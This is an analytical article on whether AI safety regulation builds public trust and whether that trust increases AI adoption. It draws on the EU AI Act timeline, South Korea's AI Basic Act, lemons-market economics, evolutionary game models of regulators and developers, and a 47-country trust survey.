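# Does Safety Regulation Build the Public Trust That AI Adoption Needs?

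## The claim that safety rules build trust and trust brings use

The trust claim is the argument that safety rules raise public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) and that this trust increases its use. Governments and campaigners use the claim to answer the charge that rules hold the technology back. If it is true, a safety law helps the industry it restrains by bringing in users who would otherwise have stayed away. A safety law may still be worth having for the harm it prevents even if the claim is false, but its supporters would lose their economic argument for it.

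### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for the law that became the AI Act, makes this claim most fully. It describes lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with too little investment and too few skills. It argues that a clear set of European rules would "build trust among consumers and businesses in AI" and therefore speed up uptake. The passage cites no study showing that rules build trust or that trust speeds up uptake.

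The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, kept the idea. Its purposes, listed on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, include the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and repeats the aim in its first recital (a numbered reason at the head of an EU law). The Commission's *AI Act* web page makes a stronger claim, that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This could mean that trust would be justified or that people will feel it, and a law has far more control over the first.

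Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, launched the draft rules with the words "trust is a must, not a nice-to-have". Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs an initiative on trust in technology governance, quoted the line with approval in the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022). But she added that regulators have to earn trust too, by enforcing the law where people can see it.

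In Britain the claim comes mainly from campaigners who want a law that the government has not proposed. Octavia Field Reid of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, said in *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) that there would be no greater obstacle to realising AI's benefits than low public trust. Field Reid's colleague Imogen Parker advised ministers in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that making sure AI is "safe before sale" is the faster route to public confidence, and so to use. Ministers had favoured the opposite order, with the prime minister promising to test and understand AI before regulating it.

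South Korea put trust in the name of its AI law, which the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives in English as the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The purpose clause, as translated in CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, aims to protect human rights and to make the country more competitive through essential rules for sound AI development and "the establishment of trust". Korean legislators thus treated trust as a means to national competitiveness, but they did not say in that clause, as the Commission did in its White Paper, that trust works by speeding up the use of AI.

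A more cautious version of the argument is that safety rules prevent the loss of trust. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, warned in its response to the Commission, *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needs to flourish. On this reasoning, the rules can work without anyone noticing them, because they prevent scandals that would drive people away.

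Opponents say that safety rules slow AI down and that they reassure nobody, and the evidence for these two complaints comes from different sources. On the first, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and it calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". EU lawmakers conceded part of the point in the recitals to those amendments, writing that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

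The complaint about reassurance draws more on psychology than on law. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers can program a safe system but cannot program trust, and that regulators cannot write trust into law, because people form it from impressions, often on thin evidence. They expect safer systems to generally win more trust, but say this is not guaranteed. A critic could be right about the cost of the AI Act and wrong about whether it reassures people, or vice versa.

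### Two links, and the evidence each one needs

The trust claim is that safety rules increase trust in AI and that trust increases use. Either causal step can fail while the other holds. People may trust AI more under a new law but still not use it because they don't need it. Or trust may strongly affect use, but the law may do nothing to raise trust because few people have heard of it.

Even if safety rules build trust and trust increases use, the combined effect can be small, because the two effects multiply. For illustration, suppose a law leads 10 more people in every 100 to trust AI tools, and coming to trust a tool makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to use it. The law then adds two users per hundred people through trust. Evidence that the law raised trust and that trusting people use AI more would therefore not be enough to show that the law increased adoption much.

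Testing whether safety rules build trust requires comparing people who live under a rule, or know of it, with similar people who do not. A ranking of countries is weak evidence by itself, because countries whose citizens already trust their government may find it easier to pass rules, and that trust may also make their citizens calmer about AI. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling a random half of the participants about a rule, but this measures the effect of hearing about a rule for a few minutes, not of living under one.

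The second link, from trust to use, is harder to test. A researcher needs something that changes trust without changing the product, its price or people's need for it, and then a record of what people did. A correlation between trust and use doesn't show which causes the other, because people also come to trust things they use every day.

Looking only at laws and adoption figures can also mislead, because rules can change use without changing public trust. The European Commission promised citizens confidence and, in the same sentence, promised companies and public organisations "legal certainty to innovate". That certainty might lead a hospital to buy a system whatever its patients think. Some of Parker's evidence is open to this reading. Most family doctors in one British study saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adoption, and many police forces have held back from newer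 biometric tools in the absence of a legal framework. These doctors and police officers may distrust the systems, or they may equally be worried about who will be blamed if something goes wrong. Rules can also reduce use directly, by raising prices or taking products off the market.

### The terms, by way of a lift

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "trust" to mean several things. In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis complained that the whole EU framework lacked a single definition of trust, which left its account of trustworthy AI slightly circular, because AI counts as trustworthy if the EU has regulated it. The example of a lift in an unfamiliar office block is enough to show how the meanings differ.

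*Trust* is the willingness to depend on a system or organisation that could do harm, because one expects it to behave well. A visitor who steps into the lift trusts it, and also trusts its owner and mechanic without having met them. This definition is close to those that Everett and colleagues report from psychology, which centre on a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because machines have no goodwill. Everett and colleagues reply that people nonetheless treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the trust claim is about how people behave.

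*Trustworthiness* is how well the lift deserves to be depended on, given things like the wear on its brakes and the date of its last proper service. The visitor can see none of this. Bareis, following earlier philosophers, adds that trustworthiness is always for someone and with regard to something. A lift may be trustworthy for carrying eight passengers but not a grand piano. Similarly, a chatbot may draft good letters but give poor advice on drug doses.

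*Uptake* is actual use. The visitor who rides counts, and the one who meant to ride and then took the stairs does not.

*Safety regulation* means binding public rules that limit the harm a product can do, with a body to enforce them. For the lift, this means a law requiring the owner to have it inspected and an inspectorate that can shut it down. An *assurance mechanism* is any visible sign of control over a system, such as monitoring, audit, human review or certification, whether or not a law requires it. The lift's dated certificate and emergency telephone are both assurance mechanisms, and a careful owner might install them without any law. Regulation and assurance mechanisms often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which one reassures visitors.

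*Calibrated trust* is trust that is higher for safer systems and lower for riskier ones. Visitors with calibrated trust ride well-kept lifts and avoid neglected ones. Over-trust is riding a lift with failing brakes because its certificate looks official, and under-trust is climbing twelve floors to avoid a sound lift. A law that put a certificate in every lift but repaired none could raise both trust and use, as the claim predicts, while more people got hurt. The Commission's White Paper does not account for this when it calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for uptake, since people often ride unsafe lifts, usually without knowing they are unsafe.

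### A survey answer, an intention and a ride

A researcher in the lobby of the same building could measure three different things: whether visitors say they trust the lift, whether they say they plan to take it, and how many take it.

Survey answers record attitudes at the moment of asking, commit respondents to nothing, and shift with the wording of the question. Many of the most quoted answers are also hypothetical. When 72% of the British public told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, they were predicting how they would feel under future laws, and comfort is related to trust but not the same. Their answer is good evidence that people want rules, but much weaker evidence that rules would produce trust.

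An intention to use a product is a prediction about one's own behaviour, and like a statement of trust, it commits the respondent to nothing. Researchers like measuring intention because they can do it in the same questionnaire as trust, often a minute later. But this closeness is also a reason to doubt the answers, because people who have just said they trust a product are under some pressure to sound consistent when asked about using it.

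Use is behaviour, and many things besides trust affect it. Someone who is nervous about lifts may still take one to a meeting on the fourteenth floor, and someone who trusts them may take the stairs for exercise. People may use an AI tool because their employer requires it or because it is built into their phone. Everett and colleagues find mismatches between trust and use in both directions. Much research describes people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they feel anxious about new technology or see the stakes as high. Evidence for the reverse is newer and more limited. It includes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

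### Which laws are in force in December 2026

It is too early to fully test the first link, from safety rules to trust. A law can win some trust from people who hear that protection is coming, but it can earn trust through its effects, such as fewer accidents or visible penalties, only after it applies and somebody enforces it. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

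| Date | What starts to apply | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibited practices | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of national and EU enforcement for the rules already applying | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for certain older systems that generate synthetic content | Applies, since this week |
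| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Postponed |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (Annex I) | Postponed |

Lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that most resembles ordinary product safety law, which covers AI that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on credit or assists in surgery. Before the amendments, all of the Act's rules were to apply by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers also softened a duty that already applied. Companies once had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it.

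The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

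So a European survey from 2025 can show how people felt about the promised law or its first bans, but not how they responded to enforcement, which began in August 2026. Nobody can observe a response to the high-risk duties before the end of 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, providers of generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and may have to label what it generates. Operators of high-impact systems need risk management plans, human oversight and records. Very large models can face separate safety duties, and one criterion is whether training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For at least the first year, however, the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines, except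 in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

Korean companies are unsure what the law requires of them. In September, 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026), an article in the *Electronic Times*, reported that 212 of the 461 online queries to the government's help desk concerned the transparency duty, and that firms still could not tell which systems counted as high-impact. The government has begun to rewrite its guidelines on that question. According to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), a report in the daily *Seoul Shinmun*, it aims to publish them in January 2027 and will do so by the middle of that year at the latest, partly to clear up confusion in medicine and transport.

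## How a safety rule could produce trust

Suppose a new law requires apps that check photos of moles for skin cancer to pass an accuracy test before sale. A law like this can raise trust in a product only if firms change what they sell, and people learn of the rule, believe that somebody enforces it, and conclude that the product is now less likely to hurt them.

### Where the chain can break

The maker of a poor app will improve it only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. If the improvement costs €500,000 and the fine is €2 million, but only one offender in ten gets caught, breaking the law costs €200,000 on average, which is less than the improvement. The maker may also do the paperwork and leave the app as it was. Bareis sees this danger in the EU's AI Act, which lets some providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity, and doubts that profit-seeking companies will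 be strict with themselves.

Even if the apps improve, users may not find out, and the same is true under any AI law. Users can't easily see the improvement themselves, because someone whose melanoma an app catches this year doesn't know that last year's version would have missed it. Users who know about the law may also think that nobody checks whether companies comply. Koreans who have read that the science ministry is mostly deferring fines under the AI Basic Act have good reason to think so.

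Finally, the rule may not address what people fear. An accuracy test does not reassure someone who worries that the app will pass their photographs to an insurer. If half of all users hear of the law, half of those believe it is enforced, and half of those connect it with their own worry, the law reassures one user in eight, however much the apps have improved.

In *Regulating for trust* (2023), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues took 16 factors that affect trust in AI from research on automation and asked what regulation could do to each. They judged that law is more likely to influence trust by regulating the kinds of task AI may perform than by making people aware of their own complacency or of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. A likely reason is that restricting tasks changes the situation for everybody at once, while an awareness campaign has to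 change how each user thinks. Their framework sorts regulatory strategies by plausibility and does not measure the effect of any law.

### Lemons, and a worked example

The best argument that a rule could raise both trust and use comes from economics. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took the used-car market as his example. Sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so all cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

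Akerlof showed with a small calculation that a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody sells anything. Akerlof therefore counts lost honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheats take.

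When customers cannot tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one, careful developers are at a disadvantage, like the owner of a good used car who cannot prove its quality. Suppose a good system is worth 10 to its user and a bad one is worth −30. If a share *q* of systems is good, using one is worth 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 75%. At 70%, users lose 2 on average, so sensible people stay away. A rule that raises the share to 90% raises the average value to 6.

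| Share of systems that are good | Share people believe are good | What people do | Average result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Stay away | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | Use | +6 |
| 70% | 95% | Use | −2 |
| 90% | 70% | Stay away | 0, missing a gain of 6 |

Supporters of the trust claim have the second row in mind. In the third row, a publicity campaign or an empty certificate has persuaded people that 95% of systems are good when the true share is still 70%. They expect to gain 8 but actually lose 2. Trust and use have both risen, so surveys and sales figures would look the same as after a successful law. The last row shows a law that worked without anyone noticing.

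The threshold also means that the size of an improvement does not predict its effect on use. A law that raises the share of good systems from 40% to 70% adds no users, while one that raises it from 74% to 76% leads people to start using AI. Real people differ in what they stand to gain or lose, so their thresholds would vary and use would rise more gradually.

Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know more than buyers. He noted that if both sides are equally unsure which cars are good, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. AI developers often don't know how their own systems will behave, and in those cases the lemons problem is a weaker argument for a safety rule. A testing requirement could still help by producing knowledge that nobody had. Akerlof also listed remedies that need no safety law, such as guarantees and brand names. Customers disappointed by a brand can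 retaliate by not buying it again, so a well-known AI company has a reputation to lose with or without a regulator.

### Minimum standards, and who gains from them

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979) turned Akerlof's idea into a case for regulation. Leland showed that falling quality is a general feature of markets where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some of them, though it is not generally the ideal solution. In this model, the government can see quality but consumers cannot. The standard removes the worst goods, the price rises, and the higher price draws better goods into the market. A standard is more likely to raise welfare where quality costs little to provide. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification, which marks good providers without banning the others, would probably be better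 than a minimum standard.

Later economists have narrowed this case. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that lemons problems are general but found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society. Leland had concluded that such markets supply too little quality and that licensing always helps, but neither conclusion held under different assumptions about suppliers' costs. Metzger concluded that a lemons problem alone does not justify a standard.

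Industries can also capture regulation, bending the rules to their own benefit. Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a high standard keeps competitors out. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) goes further, with a model in which standards always hurt consumers. Without a standard, the price of a service already reflects the chance of hiring a charlatan. A standard lowers that chance, and the price rises to match. It also leaves fewer providers competing, which raises the price further and leaves customers worse off. Skilled providers gain, which would explain why trade groups so often lobby for strict rules.

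The two models differ mainly over supply. Leland assumes that higher prices bring in more good providers, while Berk and van Binsbergen assume that skill is scarce and no price will produce more of it. Both assumptions partly fit AI. A company can offer a finished system to millions more people at modest cost, but few companies have the engineers and computing power to build the most advanced systems. So the capture argument applies best to rules for the largest AI models. Such a rule could make systems safer and increase trust but still reduce use by raising prices.

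### Fines and compensation

A user who knows nothing about a product's quality may still trust its maker not to risk a large fine or a lawsuit. Compensation also directly reduces the user's expected loss. Suppose a good system gains the user 10 and a bad one loses them 30. If the maker of a bad system must pay the user 20, the loss falls to 10, and use is worthwhile on average when more than half of all systems are good. At 70% good, the expected gain is 4, although no system has improved.

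That gain could disappear, because payouts would average 6 per use, and if all prices rose by 6 the user would lose 2 again. The lasting benefit is that careful firms can undercut careless ones, since makers of bad systems owe 20 on every use and makers of good ones owe nothing. This works only if victims can prove what happened. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that AI's opacity makes legal compliance hard to check, and that people may never suspect that an algorithm discriminated against them, so they are less likely to sue.

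### Trusting the system of rules instead of the firm

Knowles and Richards doubt that the public can judge AI products at all. People often do not know that they are dealing with AI, and they meet too many systems to assess each one. Similarly, most airline passengers know nothing about the engine but trust the arrangements that keep unsafe aircraft on the ground. Sociologists call this institution-based trust. Knowles and Richards say that for AI, the institution is the wider set of rules that companies must follow and the resources for enforcing them, rather than any one company.

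Knowles and Richards borrow from the sociologist Anthony Giddens an account of what an institution needs to earn trust. It needs signs that people recognize, as patients recognize a white coat, norms that it visibly upholds by punishing those who break them, and people with the power to make firms comply. Trust grows when all of these work together and weakens when one fails. A rule loses its legitimacy if nobody punishes firms for breaking it, and a certificate becomes uninformative if its meaning varies by issuer. Because the public conduct of officials and companies matters, Knowles and Richards recommend that both announce when they have found and withdrawn a harmful system. They warn against concealing such cases or letting every company certify itself.

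Knowles and Richards's main practical proposal is documentation that outside auditors can check. They do not expect the public to read it. They argue that people need to know that someone with the skill to examine a system also has the authority to act on the result. Explaining to the public how an AI system works could erode trust, in their view, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves.

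If this is right, people can come to trust AI without every step in the chain. A patient could trust the mole-checking app without having heard of the law behind it, because they have a general sense that the authorities control medical products. But Knowles and Richards offer a theory and no data on whether visible sanctions reassure people. News of a withdrawn system could equally convince people that AI is dangerous.

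Knowles and Richards's argument also casts doubt on the second link, from trust to use. They say that the public are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it, so distrust will not show up as lost sales. When a bank scores loan applications with an algorithm, the bank chooses to use it, and the applicant does not. Public trust could then affect votes, complaints and lawsuits more than uptake. Knowles and Richards wrote before ChatGPT, and people do choose whether to open a chatbot, but their point still holds for much of the AI in banks, workplaces and public offices.

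### Borrowing the regulator's credibility

An approval mark can also work more simply, by extending the approving body's reputation to an unknown firm. This works only if people trust that body. Akerlof made this point about schools that certify talent, whose diplomas do not help even their best pupils if employers do not believe the school. A competent regulator's approval likewise does not help if the public distrusts the regulator, and a regulator can lose credibility it once had.

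Experiments on trust in government suggest that ability alone would not be enough to earn trust. In *The causes of perceived government trustworthiness*, Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2024) asked 11,930 people in Britain, Croatia, Spain, Argentina and France which of two invented governments, with randomly varied features, they would trust more. Acting in citizens' interests mattered most, followed by competence and integrity, which mattered about equally. When a government did not act in citizens' interests, people trusted it less if it was competent.

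The study used imaginary governments, not regulators, and did not ask about AI. But the result fits the worry about regulatory capture. If people believe an AI regulator works for the industry, hiring better engineers for it may not make people trust it more, and may even make them more suspicious.

The state is a particularly awkward guarantor of AI that it uses itself. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, cite the Dutch tax authorities, whose self-learning system for spotting childcare benefit fraud was biased against people on lower incomes and ethnic minorities. A parent screened by that system would be asking one part of the government to vouch for another. Lahusen and colleagues conclude that research on trust has to consider together the machine, the officials who use it and the rules around it, because a failure in one affects the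 others.

### A game between users, developers and regulators

In the arguments so far, the regulator is either reliable or unreliable from the start. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled what would make it do its job. Their model has three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or refuse it. Developers build it safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. Regulators enforce the rules, also at a cost, or cut corners. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so the players need not be fully rational. Each tends to copy others in the same population who are doing better.

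The table shows the payoffs, using values from one set of simulations by Alalawi and colleagues. Here ε is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system, and it is negative if the system does net harm.

| What happens | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User adopts a safe system | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 if enforcing, 4 if not |
| User adopts an unsafe system, regulator enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
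| User adopts an unsafe system, regulator does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| User refuses | 0 | −0.5 if safe, 0 if unsafe | −0.5 if enforcing, 0 if not |

In every row the regulator earns more by not enforcing, so regulators stop enforcing, and developers then do better by skipping safety. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is of some use to them (ε above 0) and refuse it if it harms them (ε below 0). Heavier fines don't change this, because regulators don't impose them. The example of good and bad systems above is a special case of this model, with a benefit of 10 and ε at −3, and the model gives the same 75% threshold.

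Alalawi and colleagues tried two fixes. In one, the government pays regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. This restores some enforcement, but it can come and go in cycles. Once enforcement makes developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe systems come back. If unsafe AI does users net harm, trust never develops under this scheme.

The other repair makes each regulator's record public, so that users can adopt only where the regulator enforces. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns 0 instead of 4, and one that does earns 3.5. Trust, enforcement and safe development become dominant together, even when unsafe AI is harmful. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it exceeds the 4 the regulator earns from adoption, and the scheme fails. If unsafe AI is still mildly useful, adoption is then lower than when users trusted unconditionally.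 Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced systems, because testing them takes expensive computing and scarce experts.

The good outcome depends heavily on the assumption that regulators earn money only when people use AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play the same game, suggests this might happen if a tax on AI sales funded the regulator or if governments spent more on regulation as uptake grew. An agency with a fixed budget would not lose funding when people stopped using AI. Users would also need to know which regulators do their job, which is difficult when they may not know that a regulator exists.

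*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, changes the model's definition of trust. The earlier version counted adoption as trust, so it assumed the second link and could not test it. In the new version, users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and trusting means checking less often, because each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every time. Others start to trust the developer after three good experiences, or stop adopting after three bad ones, and then check only a quarter of the time.

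The model has three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, and safe AI that everybody uses. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety. But if unsafe AI harms users, the outcome in which nobody uses AI is also stable, however high the penalty. Developers without customers have no reason to pay for safety, and users who see no safe systems have no reason to start using AI. That analysis assumes infinitely large populations. In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, where players occasionally tried a new strategy at random, users gradually moved from refusing AI to always adopting it as the penalty rose, and developers moved to building it safely. So in this model, a strict law can create trust, and not just sustain it, only if some users and developers try something new.

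Bashir and colleagues also found that users who occasionally check on developers help keep them honest. In simulations, they set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, which made the penalty far too weak to deter anyone. When the cost of checking was low, developers still built safe systems. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at 1 most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. The researchers conclude in their abstract that regulation alone is not enough, although they find in their analysis that a strong enough penalty can keep AI both safe and widely used. This version of the model, though, penalizes unsafe developers automatically, so it leaves out the problem of lazy regulators.

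Journalists might do some of the checking. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can follow either careful media, which cost something, or free media that are right half the time. Safe AI and wide adoption emerged only when the careful reports were accurate enough and neither the reports nor safety cost too much. The paper's real-world example is Google's AI search summaries, which suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024. Google adjusted the feature after the story spread.

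Nobody has yet tested these models against real users and regulators, and Alalawi and colleagues ask for such tests. The models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions must hold for a safety rule to produce trust.

### When a rule is news of a danger

Unlike the users in all these games, real users often don't know how bad an unsafe system would be, and they may treat the law as evidence of danger. Someone who had never worried about mole-checking apps might hear of a law regulating them and reasonably suspect that lawmakers acted only because something had gone wrong.

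With the payoffs used earlier, imagine an optimist who thinks that 90% of AI systems are good and expects to gain 6. The optimist hears of a strict new law, decides that AI must have been much worse than it seemed, and guesses that only 70% of systems are good even with the law. That is below the threshold for using AI, so the optimist stops just as AI becomes safer. A pessimist who had put the share at 50% also moves to 70% after hearing the news. The pessimist now trusts AI more but still doesn't use it, so the law leaves AI with one fewer user.

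Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer studied how regulation emerged for AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and retail self-checkouts. They found that distrust accompanies an issue becoming political, which commonly leads to regulation, and they argue that distrust probably helped cause the EU's AI rules. Regulated products will therefore often be ones that people already distrusted, so a simple comparison with unregulated products could make rules seem to reduce trust even if they increase it.

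This does not show that laws frighten anyone. If distrust comes first, many people already know about the danger, and they learn from a law mainly that somebody is dealing with it. A law's signal that AI is risky should damage trust most among people who had not thought about the risk. Disclosure requirements are the most likely to reach them. For example, South Korea's mandatory notice that a user is dealing with AI can reach someone who has never heard of the law's other protections.

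## What international surveys show about regulation and trust in AI

In surveys covering dozens of countries, people who think the rules for AI are good enough tend to trust and use AI more than people who do not. This is the most direct survey evidence for the first link. But most respondents know of no AI law, and their opinions of the rules do not correspond to what their country's law says.

### Most people want rules and know of none

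*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. About 1,000 people in each country answered online, and in most countries the sample matched the population by age, gender and region. The researchers randomly assigned each person questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

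Seventy per cent of respondents said that AI needs regulation, from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. Only 43% thought current rules were adequate, and 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, 95% knew of none, although the EU's AI Act had been in force there since August.

Most respondents who called the rules adequate did not know of any. Although 43% called the rules adequate, only 17% of all respondents knew of a rule. At least 26 of those 43 percentage points, or six in ten of those who approved, therefore came from people who knew of none.

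Their answers may still be reasonable, because a respondent may assume that the authorities have AI under control, which is the kind of trust in institutions that Knowles and Richards described. But such an answer mostly reflects an impression of how well the country is run. People who already know AI well are the most likely to hear of a new law, and so to change that impression, since Gillespie and colleagues found that respondents with AI training or more confidence in using AI were more aware of the laws.

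The demand for rules is also unspecific. Majorities backed every form of regulation listed, from international law (76%) to a dedicated AI regulator (64%), and 65% wanted the industry that makes or uses AI to regulate it. A legislator can conclude from these answers that the public wants AI controlled, but not which kind of control would reassure people.

### What people judge when they judge the rules

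Gillespie and colleagues measured perceived adequacy of regulation, meaning a respondent's belief that existing rules are enough to make AI safe, with four statements. Respondents rated their agreement that:

- there is adequate regulation of AI
- current law helps ensure that the use of AI is safe
- there are enough governance processes to protect against problems
- there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI

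Only the first two statements are clearly about public rules. The "governance processes" could be a company's own procedures. The last statement is about comfort, which is close to trust, so someone who trusts AI is likely to agree with it regardless of the law. Some of the correlation between perceived adequacy and trust therefore comes from the wording.

The share of people who considered AI regulation adequate was highest in India (73%), Nigeria (70%) and China (69%). China had binding rules for generative AI by then, but India and Nigeria had no general AI law. The EU had just adopted its AI Act, and the share there ranged from 52% in Latvia to 23% in Finland. It was 33% in both Germany and Britain, though only Germany had an AI law. Countries enforce laws differently and other laws apply to AI too, but a 29-point gap under the same Act means that people were mostly not judging the Act.

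This comparison shows that passing the AI Act had not yet convinced most Europeans that they were protected. The survey ended a few weeks before the Act's first bans applied, so it cannot measure the law's effects in practice.

The ranking of countries also depends on who answered. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree, a far higher share than in India's population. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but income matters too. Among people who described their household income as high, 69% thought the rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. This may be because people who are doing well under the current system find it easier to believe that it works.

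Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever they read. Majorities in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said that AI needs regulation, that existing regulation is adequate, and that there is too much of it. Someone who wants a few simple rules in place of many complicated ones could hold all three views. But the same pattern would appear if people in those countries were more inclined to agree with survey statements in general, and that would inflate every correlation between positive answers.

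### How much of the link could run through trust

The three correlations that matter for the trust claim come from Gillespie and colleagues. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two things have no straight-line relationship and 1 means they have a perfect straight-line relationship in which both rise together.

| Answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Perceived adequacy of rules and trust in AI | .67 |
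| Trust in AI and use of AI | .48 |
| Perceived adequacy of rules and use of AI | .45 |

If believing in the rules affected AI use only by raising trust, the correlation between perceived adequacy and use would be the product of the other two correlations, .67 × .48, or about .32. The observed correlation is .45, so trust alone does not account for the connection between approving of the rules and using AI.

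A regression can estimate the size of each part. It asks how strongly trust goes with use among people with the same opinion of the rules, and how strongly opinion of the rules goes with use among people with the same trust. Gillespie and colleagues do not report this calculation, but their three correlations are enough for it:

- weight on trust: (.48 − .45 × .67) / (1 − .67²) ≈ .32
- weight on perceived adequacy: (.45 − .48 × .67) / (1 − .67²) ≈ .23

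The weight on trust, .32, matches the earlier .32 only by coincidence. Multiplying this weight by the .67 correlation between perceived adequacy and trust gives about .22, the part of the link between perceived adequacy and use that runs through trust. The other .23 of the observed .45 runs outside trust. People one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher on perceived adequacy were, on average, .45 standard deviations higher on use, and trust can account for about half of that difference.

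This calculation only divides up a correlation. It assumes that perceived adequacy comes first, trust second and use third, and that nothing else affects all three. If the effects were causal, they would give the trust claim some support. Rules would raise use through trust, and by a similar amount in other ways, such as by giving employers legal certainty.

A general optimism about technology, for instance, could produce the whole pattern. If optimism correlated at .79 with perceived adequacy, .85 with trust and .57 with use, it would reproduce all three figures in the table even if adequacy, trust and use had no effect on one another. Those correlations are high, so optimism is unlikely to explain everything, but even a weaker common cause would shrink both parts of the .45. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), a summary of a 30-country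 survey, reports that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook. Income is another possible common cause, since richer respondents in the Melbourne study were more likely to trust AI, to use it and to think the rules sufficient.

Combining 47 countries in one analysis is also a problem because differences between countries can produce a positive correlation even if, within every country, people's opinion of the rules has nothing to do with their use of AI. In India and Nigeria, 92% of people used AI at least every few months and at least 70% thought the rules adequate, compared with 43% and 35% in the Netherlands.

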